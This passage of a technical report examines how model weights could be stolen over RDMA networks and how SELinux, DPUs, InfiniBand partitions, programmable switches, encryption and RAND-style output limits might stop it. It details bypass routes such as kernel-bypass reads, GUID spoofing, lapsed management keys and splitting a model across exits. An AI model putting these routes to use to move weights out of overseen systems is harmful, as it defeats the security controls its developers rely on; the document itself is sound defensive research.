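If the customer later changes the rules, MasQ searches its table and moves any forbidden queue pair into an error state. SELinux does the same for partitions on InfiniBand, but MasQ works on RoCE and uses rules about IP addresses. MasQ shows that the missing check for RoCE is practical, at least where a hypervisor can intercept the set-up. On a machine without virtualisation, the kernel would have to do what the hypervisor does.

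Amazon routinely uses a rule of this kind. Its Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) lets programs in a virtual machine bypass the kernel and send data through Amazon's network card. Customers control this traffic with security groups, the lists of permitted connections they also use for ordinary networking. AWS enforces these lists outside the virtual machine, so an intruder with root access inside it can't turn them off without also stealing credentials for the cloud account.

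The rules for EFA are cruder than those for TCP. AWS tells customers to create a security group that allows all traffic between its members, both inbound and outbound. A customer can choose which machines belong to the group but can't usefully restrict what they send each other. EFA's kernel-bypass traffic also can't leave the customer's virtual network or its availability zone, a cluster of nearby data centres. To send weights further, a thief would have to use ordinary IP traffic, where the customer's kernel and firewall rules apply again.

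Cards with their own processors can also run a stateful firewall, which tracks connections instead of checking each packet separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) describes putting the packet handling in the card's built-in switch and the management software on its processor cores. Unlike the host's firewall, a firewall on the card can filter RoCE, but rules based only on addresses and ports still can't distinguish one program's RDMA traffic from another's.

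### Inspecting and recording traffic on the card

A card could also inspect the contents of packets. *RoCE BALBOA* tests this on a programmable chip (an FPGA), using a design that works alongside commercial RoCE cards at 100 Gbps. Because the design is open, its developers could add services that a buyer can't add to a closed commercial card.

One service encrypts traffic with AES and adds about 25 nanoseconds of latency. When the researchers encrypted in software instead, using all 16 cores of a server processor, they reached about 3,600 megabytes a second with gigabyte-sized buffers, less than a third of the link's capacity. Part of the shortfall came from how their test triggered the software.

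The card encrypts data in ECB mode, which the researchers chose because it treats every 16-byte block separately and so fits easily into fast hardware. Identical blocks therefore produce identical ciphertext, which can reveal patterns in the data, and ECB doesn't detect tampering. A production card would need a mode such as AES-GCM, which MACsec and PSP use.

The other service searches incoming data for malicious programs. A small neural network, trained to tell compiled malware from spreadsheets, images and text, examines a copy of the data while the card processes the packet. It takes 44 nanoseconds for each 64-byte piece, less than the card's own processing takes, so it adds no delay. It detected 97.83% of packets that contained only malware and 89.35% of those where malware was embedded in a larger message. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and even a rate of 0.1% would mean thousands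 of alarms a second on a busy 100 Gbps link.

When the card detects a suspicious packet, it marks the request and can interrupt the host's software, which decides what to do, but the card doesn't block the packet itself. To catch stolen weights, the inspection would also have to run on outgoing data and recognise weights among the similar-looking gradients and activations that a training job sends all the time. *RoCE BALBOA* didn't test that, and a thief could defeat the inspection by encrypting the weights before posting the request.

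The packet recorder may be more useful to an administrator. The researchers built it to find faults, and it can capture traffic in both directions at full speed, keep only RoCE packets and leave out their contents. The headers of an RDMA read request include the address, the length and the rkey. A permanent log of those requests would fill the gap in auditing that Kornfeld Simpson and colleagues described.

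Such a log needn't be large if the card keeps only the request headers and discards those of the data packets that follow. If clients read one megabyte at a time, a 100 Gbps link carries about 12,500 requests a second, and their headers, at about 70 bytes each, would come to less than a megabyte a second. Small reads would produce far more entries.

The chip also has room for access rules. The whole RoCE design uses 3.4% of the chip's logic, encryption another 5% and inspection 4.2%. The table that holds each connection's remote address uses 0.005%, so checking that address against a list of permitted machines should need little extra hardware.

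### Moving the connection onto the card

A card with its own processors can manage the RDMA connection itself, so that the host never holds the rkeys or controls the queue pairs that reach other machines.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on speed by moving a storage client onto a BlueField-3. With one-megabyte blocks, the card matched an ordinary server, at about 6.4 GiB per second from one drive and 10 to 11 from four. With 4-kilobyte blocks, it was 20% to 40% slower. Over TCP, large reads from one drive reached only 1.6 to 3.1 GiB per second on the card. These figures exclude the final transfer from the card to the host or a GPU.

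Model weights are large files, so the results for large blocks are the relevant ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the card could also give each customer a separate protection domain and issue short-lived rkeys that cover little memory, but they didn't test these controls. Exchanges between GPUs during training would be harder to move than storage, because they are more frequent and more sensitive to delay.

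Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, present a more general design for Marvell's OCTEON cards. A program on the host uses ordinary verbs, but the host's driver gives it only a stand-in for the queue pair. The real one is on the card, as is the memory region that other machines can reach:

1. When the program registers a buffer, the card creates a matching buffer in its own memory and returns that buffer's rkey and address.
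2. When the program posts a request, the driver and the card copy the data across PCIe.
3. Software on the card posts the request to the real queue pair.
4. The card's Linux kernel builds the RoCE packets, and the card's hardware encrypts them with MACsec.

The last step uses Linux's software RoCE driver, which sends packets through the kernel's normal network code. The transfer therefore bypasses the host's kernel but not the card's. An administrator could in principle filter the packets with an ordinary firewall on the card, and record them with tcpdump, without trusting the host. Inavolu and Hasan present the design as a way to add encryption and don't describe such a firewall.

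The extra copy and the software driver will probably make this design much slower than a hardware RoCE card. According to the slides, encryption will run at full line rate, but they include no measurements of the whole path. Copying through the card's memory also loses much of the benefit of sending data directly from a GPU.

### Who controls the card?

The host's administrator configures an ordinary network card. Root can usually create virtual functions, change their virtual LANs and remove filtering rules. SELinux can restrict which root processes may do this, but an intruder who takes over the kernel can ignore SELinux and send the card any command the driver could. GPUBreach, which gained root access from an ordinary GPU program, shows that such a takeover is plausible.

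A DPU runs its own operating system on its own processors and can have a different administrator from the host. The host can reach the network only through the card's built-in switch. An intruder on the host can still post RDMA requests, but can't change the switch's rules without also breaking into the card.

Buying a DPU doesn't guarantee this separation. NVIDIA documents three ways to run a BlueField:

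| Mode | Who sets the network rules | Effect of a compromised host |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The host | The intruder can change the rules |
| DPU mode | The card's processors | The rules stay, unless the intruder uses the host's management access to the card |
| Zero-trust mode | The card's processors | The rules stay, and the host has no management access |

In NIC mode, the BlueField behaves like an ordinary card. NVIDIA makes this the default for its BlueField-3 SuperNICs, which it sells for traffic between GPUs. Its reference designs for AI clusters tend to put DPUs on the storage and management networks and use ordinary cards or SuperNICs between GPUs. An operator may therefore have well-guarded DPUs in every server while the fastest route out of GPU memory goes through cards that the host controls. NVLink traffic does not pass through any of these cards.

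The administrator also has to trust the card's firmware, because nobody outside the vendor can easily check whether it applies the rules correctly. Vendors sign their firmware so that a card refuses modified versions, but a signature doesn't prove that the code has no flaws. In 2010, researchers at France's national cybersecurity agency took control of a Broadcom network card by sending it packets that exploited a flaw in its remote management software. NVIDIA has since disclosed and fixed flaws in how BlueField cards check privileges, including one in 2025 that could let someone with local access change the card's configuration.

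Moving the policy to a DPU therefore replaces one large piece of trusted software with another. The DPU doesn't run the users' programs, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach it. But it has its own full operating system to patch, and a flaw there could expose the traffic of every program on the host.

### Passing a label to the card

No published system appears to pass an SELinux label to a network card. On InfiniBand, SELinux uses the label to decide whether a program may join a partition, but the card receives only the partition key. With Hefty's job keys, the kernel would similarly turn a process's identity into a number that the card can compare. Inavolu and Hasan connect their cards to Kubernetes, the software that assigns containers to machines. A container can request a card that supports RDMA and MACsec, and Kubernetes finds one without considering the container's security label.

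The card could probably check a short number instead of the SELinux label. Labels are text strings whose meaning depends on the machine's policy, and a short number is easier to check in 80 nanoseconds. The kernel would have to attach the number when it creates the queue pair, and the card would have to stop the program from changing it. The number would still describe the program and not the data.

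A number supplied by the host is also only as reliable as the host's kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel could give a malicious program trainer_t's number, and a separately managed DPU couldn't detect this. The DPU's own destination rules don't depend on that number. If they allow the machine to reach only the training cluster and its storage, the intruder can misuse those connections but can't connect to anything else through that card.

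## Can the switch enforce the policy?

A network switch can keep enforcing a rule after an intruder has taken over a host, because the host's kernel doesn't control the switch. InfiniBand switches can block traffic between machines in different partitions, and researchers have programmed Ethernet switches to check the memory addresses in RDMA requests. Neither kind of switch carries NVLink traffic, which has its own switches and partitions.

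### How InfiniBand keeps machines apart

SELinux can control which programs on a machine may use an InfiniBand partition, but the subnet manager decides which partitions the machine belongs to. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes how it does this:

1. The administrator assigns machines to partitions in NVIDIA's management software.
2. When a machine joins the network, the subnet manager writes a table of partition keys into its network card.
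3. If the administrator has turned on enforcement by switches, the subnet manager also writes the partition settings into the neighbouring switch port.
4. A program that opens a connection picks a position in the card's table. It can't supply a key of its own.
5. The receiving card or the switch discards any packet whose partition key doesn't match its table.

According to NVIDIA's switch documentation, enforcement by switches is optional, but it matters when someone untrusted has root access to a machine. Oracle's cloud rents out whole machines on an InfiniBand network and gives customers root access to them. Oracle says its cards accept only signed firmware, so a customer can't install a version that ignores partitions. Its switches check each packet again when it arrives from a machine and when it leaves for one. They report mismatches to the subnet manager so Oracle can investigate.

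Fifteen of a partition key's 16 bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the port is a full or a limited member. Full members can communicate with every port in the partition, but limited members can't communicate with each other. An administrator could use this to let many machines read from a storage server but not send data to one another.

The default partition contains all the machines so that the subnet manager can reach them. If the machines are full members, they can also reach each other through it, whatever other partitions the administrator has created. Oracle therefore makes its customers' machines limited members of the default partition.

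The switch checks which partitions a machine belongs to, not which program is sending. An intruder who takes over a training machine can therefore send weights over any partition the machine belongs to, but no others.

### Who can change the partitions?

The subnet manager configures cards and switches by sending management packets over the same network that carries the data. If a host could send such packets, it might add itself to the training partition. InfiniBand uses several management keys to prevent this.

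| Key | What it protects |
|---|---|
| M_Key | A port's configuration, including its partition table |
| SM_Key | The handover from one subnet manager to another |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests for information about the network, and changes to its records |
| VS_Key | Functions that NVIDIA's diagnostic tools use |

A device rejects a configuration change that doesn't include the right M_Key. These keys work like passwords. NVIDIA's security overview describes them as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations, so someone who read a key from a management packet could presumably use it. In a June 2026 article, NVIDIA said that partitions keep customers "cryptographically" separated, but its overview doesn't support that.

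The subnet manager can give every port a different M_Key, which limits the damage if one leaks. According to NVIDIA's manual, the subnet manager calculates each key from the port's hardware identifier and a central value. Oracle uses a separate key for each device and replaces the keys daily. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* also recommend daily replacement.

M_Key protection can expire so that a network can recover if its subnet manager fails. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for a response. If none comes within a set time, the device stops requiring the key. NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds, so a subnet manager that is offline for a minute could leave ports unprotected. Oracle addresses this with a firmware setting that stops customers' machines from sending any subnet management packets, and it locks the setting before handing over the machines.

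An intruder may also get into a partition by impersonating another machine. The subnet manager recognises each card by a 64-bit hardware identifier, the GUID. Oracle found that a customer with root access could change GUIDs, although NVIDIA has described them as making spoofing "nearly impossible". NVIDIA's security overview also warns that an untrusted card could report a false GUID.

If two cards report the same GUID, the subnet manager may disconnect both, so an impersonator could at least disconnect the real machine. To prevent this, Oracle collects the GUIDs while the racks are still in the factory and gives the subnet manager a file that lists which GUID belongs at each switch port. If a GUID appears at the wrong port, the subnet manager disables only that port.

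Operators don't always turn these protections on. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 cloud providers, including two with badly configured InfiniBand keys. In one, the default partition was still open and the SA_Key was wrong. A standard diagnostic tool listed 532 hostnames and endpoints there, some belonging to other customers. In the other, the provider had set no M_Key and had made the test machines full members of the default partition. The testers could find 80 machines on the network but couldn't get their own four machines to answer each other.

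Nanos and colleagues report seeing names on these networks but do not report reading other customers' data. However, full membership of the default partition removes the barrier that should stop machines from exchanging data. Without an M_Key, a customer might also have been able to change the configuration.

NVIDIA acknowledges that customers underuse these features and now offers ready-made security profiles. The choice of profile matters because "Bare Metal Cloud" turns on partitions, but NVIDIA lists full protection of the management keys only under "Secured Bare Metal Cloud".

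RoCE has no subnet manager, but ordinary Ethernet switches can also keep machines apart. On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a machine can't use the network until it has authenticated itself through the 802.1X standard. Oracle's control system then configures the switch port for the right cluster. That system is on a separate network, so unlike a subnet manager, it can't receive packets from customers' machines over the cluster network.

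### Bedrock's checks on senders

Partitions and virtual LANs limit which machines can communicate, but they don't restrict what one machine may do with another's memory. In *Bedrock*, Xing, Hsu and colleagues (2022) added such restrictions to RoCE v2 by programming the switch. They wrote the checks in P4, a language for network hardware, and ran them on a switch with Intel's Tofino chip. Bedrock works with existing network cards, operating systems and RDMA libraries.

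The switch checks that a packet's sender address belongs to the port where the packet arrived, and drops the packet if an intruder has used another machine's address. If the intruder uses their own machine's address, the receiving card rejects the packet because it doesn't match the connection. Root access doesn't help, since the intruder still can't change which cable the machine uses.

This check can't separate two users of the same machine, whose packets arrive at the same port. It therefore wouldn't stop *NeVerMore*'s local attacker. Bedrock deals with this by running small eBPF programs on the hosts, which can monitor kernel operations:

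1. When a program creates a queue pair, the eBPF code records its number together with the program's process ID.
2. When the program connects the queue pair, the code checks that the program owns it. It then replaces the server's queue pair number in the request with the program's own.
3. The card puts the program's number in each packet, in the field that normally holds the destination.
4. The switch next to the server looks up the real destination, writes it into the packet and forwards it.

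A program therefore can't reach another program's connection by guessing its number. Bedrock puts the sender's queue pair number in the packet without using the new packet format that Taranov and colleagues proposed. The switch's table presumably also has to include the sender's address, because cards on different machines often use the same queue pair numbers.

The eBPF code could probably record a program's SELinux label as well as its process ID. The switch could then apply a rule about trainer_t, though Xing and colleagues didn't try this. The label would be only as reliable as the host's kernel, as would a number passed to the network card. Software that creates queue pairs through DevX, as GPU-initiated networking does, might also need separate monitoring code.

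### Checking memory ranges in the switch

Bedrock compares the memory address, length and operation in each RDMA request with rules in the switch. An administrator can group queue pairs and, for example, let one group read a range of memory and another read and write it. The switch refuses any request that no rule allows.

These rules are harder to store than they sound. Memory addresses are 48 bits long, but the Tofino chip can compare ranges of only 20 bits at a time. The simplest solution is to split each address into three 16-bit parts. In the paper's example, a client may access addresses from 0000 FF00 0000 to 00FF 00FF FFFF, a span of about 1.1 terabytes. (Each group of four hexadecimal digits is one 16-bit part.)

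The switch can't check the three parts independently, because the permitted values of the middle part depend on the first. It needs three rules:

| Rule | First part | Middle part | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | FF00 to FFFF | Any |
| 2 | 0001 to 00FE | Any | Any |
| 3 | 00FF | 0000 to 00FF | Any |

For example, the address 0000 FF80 0000 matches rule 1. The address 00FF 0100 0000 is just past the end of the range and matches none of the rules.

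The switch also has to check where the request ends, or a client could start inside the range and read beyond it. The end can't come before the start, so if the start matches rule 1, the end may match any of the three rules. If the start matches rule 2, the end may match rule 2 or 3, and if the start matches rule 3, the end must match rule 3 too. A single table would therefore need six entries for this one range.

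Bedrock saves space in three ways. It can check addresses to the nearest 4-kilobyte page, which leaves 36 bits to compare, so two parts are enough. It can also use separate tables for the start and end of a range. The example still takes six entries, three in each table, but each entry describes one address instead of two. Finally, when all addresses in a range begin with the same digits, Bedrock moves those digits into a more plentiful kind of memory that checks for exact matches.

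With object sizes from Twitter's data, these methods let the switch hold 26% more rules than the simple design. With two other datasets, it held roughly three and seven times as many. The switch held fewer than 30,000 rules in every test. That would be tight for a storage service with millions of small objects, but an AI cluster might need far fewer rules, because model weights usually occupy a few large buffers. The administrator's software would have to update the rules whenever a program moved its buffers.

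Bedrock's rules protect a server's memory from other machines, but they do less to stop a program on the server from sending weights out. An RDMA write contains the address where the data will arrive but not the address it came from, so the switch can't check whether the data came from a buffer of weights. An RDMA read contains the source address, but a program could first copy the weights into a buffer that other machines are allowed to read.

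### A log outside the host

Bedrock also records RDMA requests, which the host's audit log can't. The switch extracts details such as the queue pair, memory address and operation from each request, then sends them to a separate server, with eight requests in each log packet. The switch doesn't log the data packets that follow each request. If someone read a 140-gigabyte model one megabyte at a time, the switch would record 140,000 requests in 17,500 log packets.

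An intruder on the host can't delete this log. An investigator could use it to see which connection read a block of memory and when, and could use the eBPF records to link that connection to a process. But the log contains only addresses, so to work out whether the reads copied model weights, the investigator would also need a record of what each program kept at those addresses at the time.

In the paper's test of silent copying, the researchers measured how fast the switch could log requests and found that one processor core was enough to receive the log. They don't describe anyone using the log to find a theft.

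### How well Bedrock worked

Xing and colleagues tested Bedrock on a switch with 32 ports of 100 Gbps each, using machines with 25 Gbps ConnectX-4 cards. They repeated attacks from *ReDMArk* and *Pythia*.

| Attack | Result with Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Impersonating another client | The switch or the receiving card dropped the packets |
| Sending 1,000 malformed packets to break a connection | The switch dropped all of them |
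| Using forbidden memory or operations | The switch blocked every attempt |
| Using up the card's queue pairs | The switch limited each user to 1,000; without the limit, the attacker took over 20,000 in 80 seconds |
| Flooding the server with requests | The switch blocked the attacker, and the other client's speed recovered |
| Timing reads to learn what another client had read | Software found the pattern in the log, and the switch then blocked the attacker |

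The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the defences that rely on traffic patterns. A training job can suddenly start sending a lot of data for legitimate reasons, and a limit set too low could interrupt it.

Bedrock had little effect on speed. Setting up a queue pair took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. Requests of 16 to 4,096 bytes took 3.2% longer on average, and throughput fell by 1%. When the same checks ran on a programmable network card, throughput varied much more and fell by up to 53%.

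However, the defences use a lot of the switch's capacity, which a production switch also needs for its ordinary work. At its maximum size, the table of memory rules took up 69% of the memory for range comparisons. Logging and traffic monitoring would use about 96% of the units that update stored counters if both ran at once.

### What Bedrock takes for granted

Bedrock assumes that the network and the servers are trustworthy and that only clients are malicious. This suits a storage service better than a training job, in which every machine acts as both client and server. If an intruder takes over a machine, its eBPF code is no longer reliable, but the switch can still check the machine's address because that check doesn't depend on the host.

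Bedrock's switch can check only traffic that passes through it. Two containers on the same machine may be able to exchange data through their shared network card without the data reaching the switch.

Separating users on one machine also interferes with RoCE's checksum, which covers each packet from one card to the other. When Bedrock's switch changes the queue pair number, the checksum becomes wrong, and the Tofino chip can't easily calculate a new one. The researchers therefore turned the checksum off, arguing that it is redundant because Ethernet has its own.

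That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Ethernet's checksum protects a packet on only one link at a time. If a faulty switch damages the data and then calculates a new Ethernet checksum, the receiving card may accept the damaged packet. Turning off the RoCE checksum doesn't make forgery easier, but it could leave a cluster with corrupted weights and no error message. An administrator who gives each machine to only one user can leave the checksum on and still use Bedrock's address checks, memory rules and log.

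The hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone hoping to use Bedrock today. Intel (2024) announced the end of both generations of Tofino, with final orders in October 2024 and final shipments in February 2025. Some of the software is open source, but according to a reply in the P4 forum thread *Need Help Configuring Tofino1 Switch*, Intel planned to supply the proprietary parts only until 1 January 2026.

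Other devices can run P4 programs, and Xing and colleagues name NVIDIA's Spectrum switches as one example. But Bedrock's memory rules depend heavily on the Tofino chip's table sizes and types, so moving them to another switch could take a lot of work. A new version would also need to handle the 400 Gbps links in current AI clusters.

### Encryption hides what the switch checks

Bedrock reads the queue pair number, memory address, length and operation in each request. If the sending card encrypts those fields and only the receiving card can decrypt them, the switch can't apply the memory rules, log the requests or replace the queue pair number. A site may therefore have to choose between hiding its traffic from people who tap the network and letting the network inspect it.

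Some kinds of encryption cause less trouble than others:

| Encryption | Address check | Memory rules and request log | Replacing the queue pair number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program encrypts its data before sending | Works | Work | Works |
| IPsec between the cards | Works | Don't work | Doesn't work |
| PSP with the RDMA headers left readable | Works | Could work | Doesn't work |

Google's PSP protocol has a setting called Crypt Offset that can leave the first part of a packet's contents readable while still protecting that part against tampering (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022, *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*). Google uses this to work out which applications its traffic belongs to. The switch could read a field protected this way, but if it changed the field, the receiving card would reject the packet.

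For RDMA, this would expose more than the switch needs. The rkey comes between the memory address and the length, so a switch that can read both can also read the rkey. Someone tapping the cable could read it too, although they couldn't forge a packet without the encryption key.

Other protocols are adopting the same idea. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026), which was still a draft in August 2026, proposes a modern version of the packet format that IPsec uses for encryption, with a similar setting for firewalls and other devices along the route. Rambus, which sells security designs for network chips, says that Ultra Ethernet's security layer can also leave parts of its transport headers readable.

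The administrator would have to control this setting for it to help enforce a policy. If a program could choose how much to encrypt, a malicious one could hide the fields that the switch checks. The switch should also drop any RDMA traffic it can't read, except on connections the administrator has exempted.

### Encrypting in the switch

The switch could also inspect each packet before encrypting it. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, from May 2026, tests the encryption step on a Tofino switch. The host sends ordinary RDMA packets, and the switch encrypts their contents with AES before forwarding them. The prototype doesn't include access rules like Bedrock's, but a switch that receives unencrypted packets could apply them.

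The Tofino chip has no encryption hardware, so the switch encrypts using lookup tables. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and each block takes ten rounds. The switch can perform only one round each time a packet passes through it, so it sends the packet through again for the next round. A packet with 128 bytes of data needs 80 passes, and one with 4 kilobytes would need 2,560.

| Data in each packet | Highest throughput with almost no packet loss |
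|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gbps |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gbps |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gbps |
| 128 bytes | 1.9 Gbps |

The prototype couldn't handle larger packets. It lost 18% of packets carrying 256 bytes of data, even at 0.03 Gbps, and the program for 384 bytes wouldn't compile. At 1.9 Gbps, a 140-gigabyte model would take almost ten minutes to send, compared with 2.8 seconds over an unencrypted 400 Gbps link. The prototype's rates come from tests with a packet generator, not RDMA transfers.

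The encryption is too weak and too slow for production, though the paper calls the system viable for it. It uses the same weak ECB mode as *RoCE BALBOA*. The switch can't yet decrypt packets, so software on the receiving machine has to do it. The link between the host and the switch is also unencrypted.

MACsec encrypts each link separately, so a switch like Bedrock's could still check the memory address and log the request. The packets are readable inside every switch they pass through, so the administrator has to trust all of those switches, as Bedrock already requires.

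## How could a developer keep labelled model weights from leaving over these paths?

A developer can't rely on the label alone, because SELinux attaches it to the file that holds the weights, not to the weights themselves. The developer has to decide which jobs may read that file, then limit where those jobs can send any data.

### A checkpoint that loses its label

Suppose a developer keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, in a file labelled weights_t. A training job on machine A runs as trainer_t, which may read files with that label, while an evaluation job on machine B runs as eval_t (another made-up name), which may not.

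The evaluation job requests the weights from the training job. The training job accepts, either because an intruder controls it or because someone set it up to serve any client in the cluster.

1. The training job opens the checkpoint. A's kernel compares trainer_t with weights_t and allows it.
2. The job reads the weights into its memory. The file keeps its label, but the copy in memory has none.
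3. The job copies the weights to a GPU. NVIDIA's driver records which process owns the GPU memory, but not what kind of file the data came from.
4. The job registers the GPU memory for remote reading. The network card stores an address range, the permissions and an rkey.
5. The evaluation job connects and receives the rkey. On InfiniBand, SELinux on either machine can refuse the connection if its job may not use the partition. On RoCE, SELinux has no such check.
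6. B's card requests the weights and A's card sends them. Neither kernel takes part.
7. The evaluation job saves the weights to disk. SELinux normally gives a new file the type of the directory it is in, so the copy might become scratch_t. Any program that may read scratch_t files can now read the weights.

The label stops following the data at step 2, before the job uses RDMA or the GPU. A cautious policy therefore has to treat everything trainer_t sends as possibly containing weights.

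### What each control would do

| Control | Effect on the transfer from A to B | What it depends on | If an intruder controls A's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux on InfiniBand | Refuses the connection before any data moves | Separate partitions for the two jobs, labelled keys and suitable rules | A's check fails, but B's still works |
| SELinux on RoCE | Can only keep a job off the card entirely | At least one of the jobs not needing RDMA | A's check fails, but B's still works |
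| Rules on a DPU | Block the connection by address | The traffic passing through the DPU, and the host having no control over it | The rules still work |
| Rules in a switch | Block traffic between the two machines | A and B being in different partitions or virtual LANs | The rules still work |
| Encryption | Leaves B with unreadable data if B has no key | Trusted software, not the jobs, handing out the keys | The intruder can use A's keys |
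| Limit on outbound traffic | Doesn't stop B from getting the weights, but slows their removal from the site | The limit covering every exit | The limit still works if it is outside the host |

Of these network controls, only SELinux on InfiniBand uses the jobs' labels to decide where they may connect. Rules on a DPU or in a switch depend on the job scheduler to put the evaluation job on the right machine. If the scheduler starts it on a machine in the training partition, the switch will let the weights through.

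The two jobs may also have a good reason to communicate. For example, the training job might send test scores to the evaluation job over TCP. SELinux can check each send, but it can't tell whether the message contains scores or part of the model. Blocking RDMA then slows the theft but doesn't prevent it, so the administrator still needs to limit how much data the permitted connection can carry.

Encryption is most useful before step 1. A developer could encrypt the checkpoint and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe this kind of proof as part of confidential inference, which can protect the model as well as users' data. With the checkpoint encrypted this way, the evaluation job couldn't read it from storage, but the training job could still pass on the weights.

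### How long the transfer takes

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. One 400 Gbps card could send it in 20 seconds. Eight such cards, a common number in a GPU server, could send it in 2.5 seconds if the receiving machines kept up. A 1 Gbps connection to the outside would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The US research organisation RAND advised developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits per parameter, because models still work fairly well at that precision. That assumption halves the transfer times.

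| Path | 1 TB, one byte per parameter | 500 GB, 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 400 Gbps cards | 2.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| One 400 Gbps card | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 Gbps exit | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbps exit | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbps exit | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years |

Nobody could notice the transfer and respond within 20 seconds, so rules inside the cluster have to block it in advance. If the weights leave slowly, the security team has time to act, but 2.2 hours isn't much if the theft happens at night.

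The limit also has to cover all the exits together. If 100 machines each had their own 1 Gbps connection to the outside, they could divide the model between them and send it in 80 seconds.

### Finding a way out of the data centre

Weights that reach machine B are still inside the data centre. The network between accelerators usually has no route to the outside, because operators build it only to carry traffic between GPUs. InfiniBand packets can't cross the internet without a gateway to convert them. Routers could forward RoCE v2 packets out of the data centre, but a training cluster rarely needs a route for that.

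A front-end network, separate from the RDMA network, normally handles storage, logins and outside connections. To get the weights out, a thief needs a machine connected to both networks. Most GPU servers are, since they have to load data and receive commands. The weights would probably leave such a server over TCP, where SELinux and the host firewall can check the traffic. But the thief can choose the least protected server, because RDMA can move the weights there in seconds.

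*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones. NVLink and InfiniBand connect the accelerators in the computing zone. The storage zone holds datasets and models, the access zone handles users and outside connections, and the management zone configures and monitors everything else.

This design makes a few machines outside the computing zone especially important:

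- **Storage servers** hold the checkpoints, and many jobs can reach them. If the storage system ignores SELinux labels, the evaluation job may be able to request the checkpoint directly. The storage system may also accept the relabelled copy from step 7 as an ordinary file.
- **Data transfer nodes** move files between internal storage and the outside. Guo and Tomlinson describe them as high-speed gateways, and say that some high-security sites can limit their rate. An operator has to choose between these aims, since a node that can import a large dataset quickly can often export a model just as quickly.
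- **Management hosts** can change partitions, SELinux policies and DPU rules. An intruder who controls one may be able to remove the barriers instead of finding a way around them.

The management zone also includes baseboard management controllers, small computers that let administrators control a server even when its operating system isn't running. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. Jain and colleagues say another customer's virtual machine might reach poorly isolated RDMA memory over a shared front-end or management network, though they didn't test this.

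### RAND's limits on output

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts. Level 1 is meant to withstand amateur attackers, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The higher levels rely heavily on the size of the weights.

At level 3, even authorised staff are not allowed to read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has approved, work on an isolated computer, or run their own code in an environment that limits its output. RAND suggested limiting total output to less than 1% of the model's size per year, and gave 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit. That is about 900 bits a second, several times faster than RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read.

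Approving functions is hard because even one that looks harmless can leak the whole model. RAND pointed out that a thief could repeatedly call a function that returns a single weight until they had all of them. An RDMA region with remote read permission would be far worse, because it can expose gigabytes of weights at once. Training still needs these transfers between GPUs, so the developer has to put the boundary around the whole group of machines.

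RAND also suggested giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 accounts, for a total of 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder who took over all the accounts could extract a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months. For a model of that size, the quotas are much looser than RAND's own 1% limit.

Level 4 puts the boundary around a "protected setup", which can be one device or a whole data centre. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, restricts total output to perhaps 5% of the model's size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, the model could produce only about 400 tokens a second for all outside users combined.

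A large commercial service would need many such setups, each with its own copy of the model. If the operator limited each setup's output separately, a thief could take a different part of the model from each. The numbers help explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits would be very useful and do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

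At level 5, RAND wanted the weights on a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes leaving each month by any means. That limit is looser than the level 4 limit for a 1-terabyte model, but several people have to review and approve each transfer. RAND made an exception for serving users, but this exception would require specialised tamperproof hardware that RAND said did not yet exist.

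### Later plans for level 5

RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft of the standard.

The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain all the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models, including training and inference systems. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit should hold even if nobody detects the theft.

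In the worked example, the training job would run inside an enclave and the evaluation job outside it. The evaluation job could send questions to the model and receive answers through the limited connection, but no RDMA path would join the two machines. The missing label would not matter, because the boundary applies to all data that leaves the enclave, whether or not it is labelled.

Thiergart and colleagues also restrict what can run inside. Every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. The accelerators must check signatures too, and encrypt the links between them. Even approved operations could be dangerous in combination, so the draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware check that they run in an approved order. These rules would cover code that sends data directly from a GPU, which SELinux can't check.

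The limit on outbound traffic works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only combined results. They haven't decided how low the limit should be.

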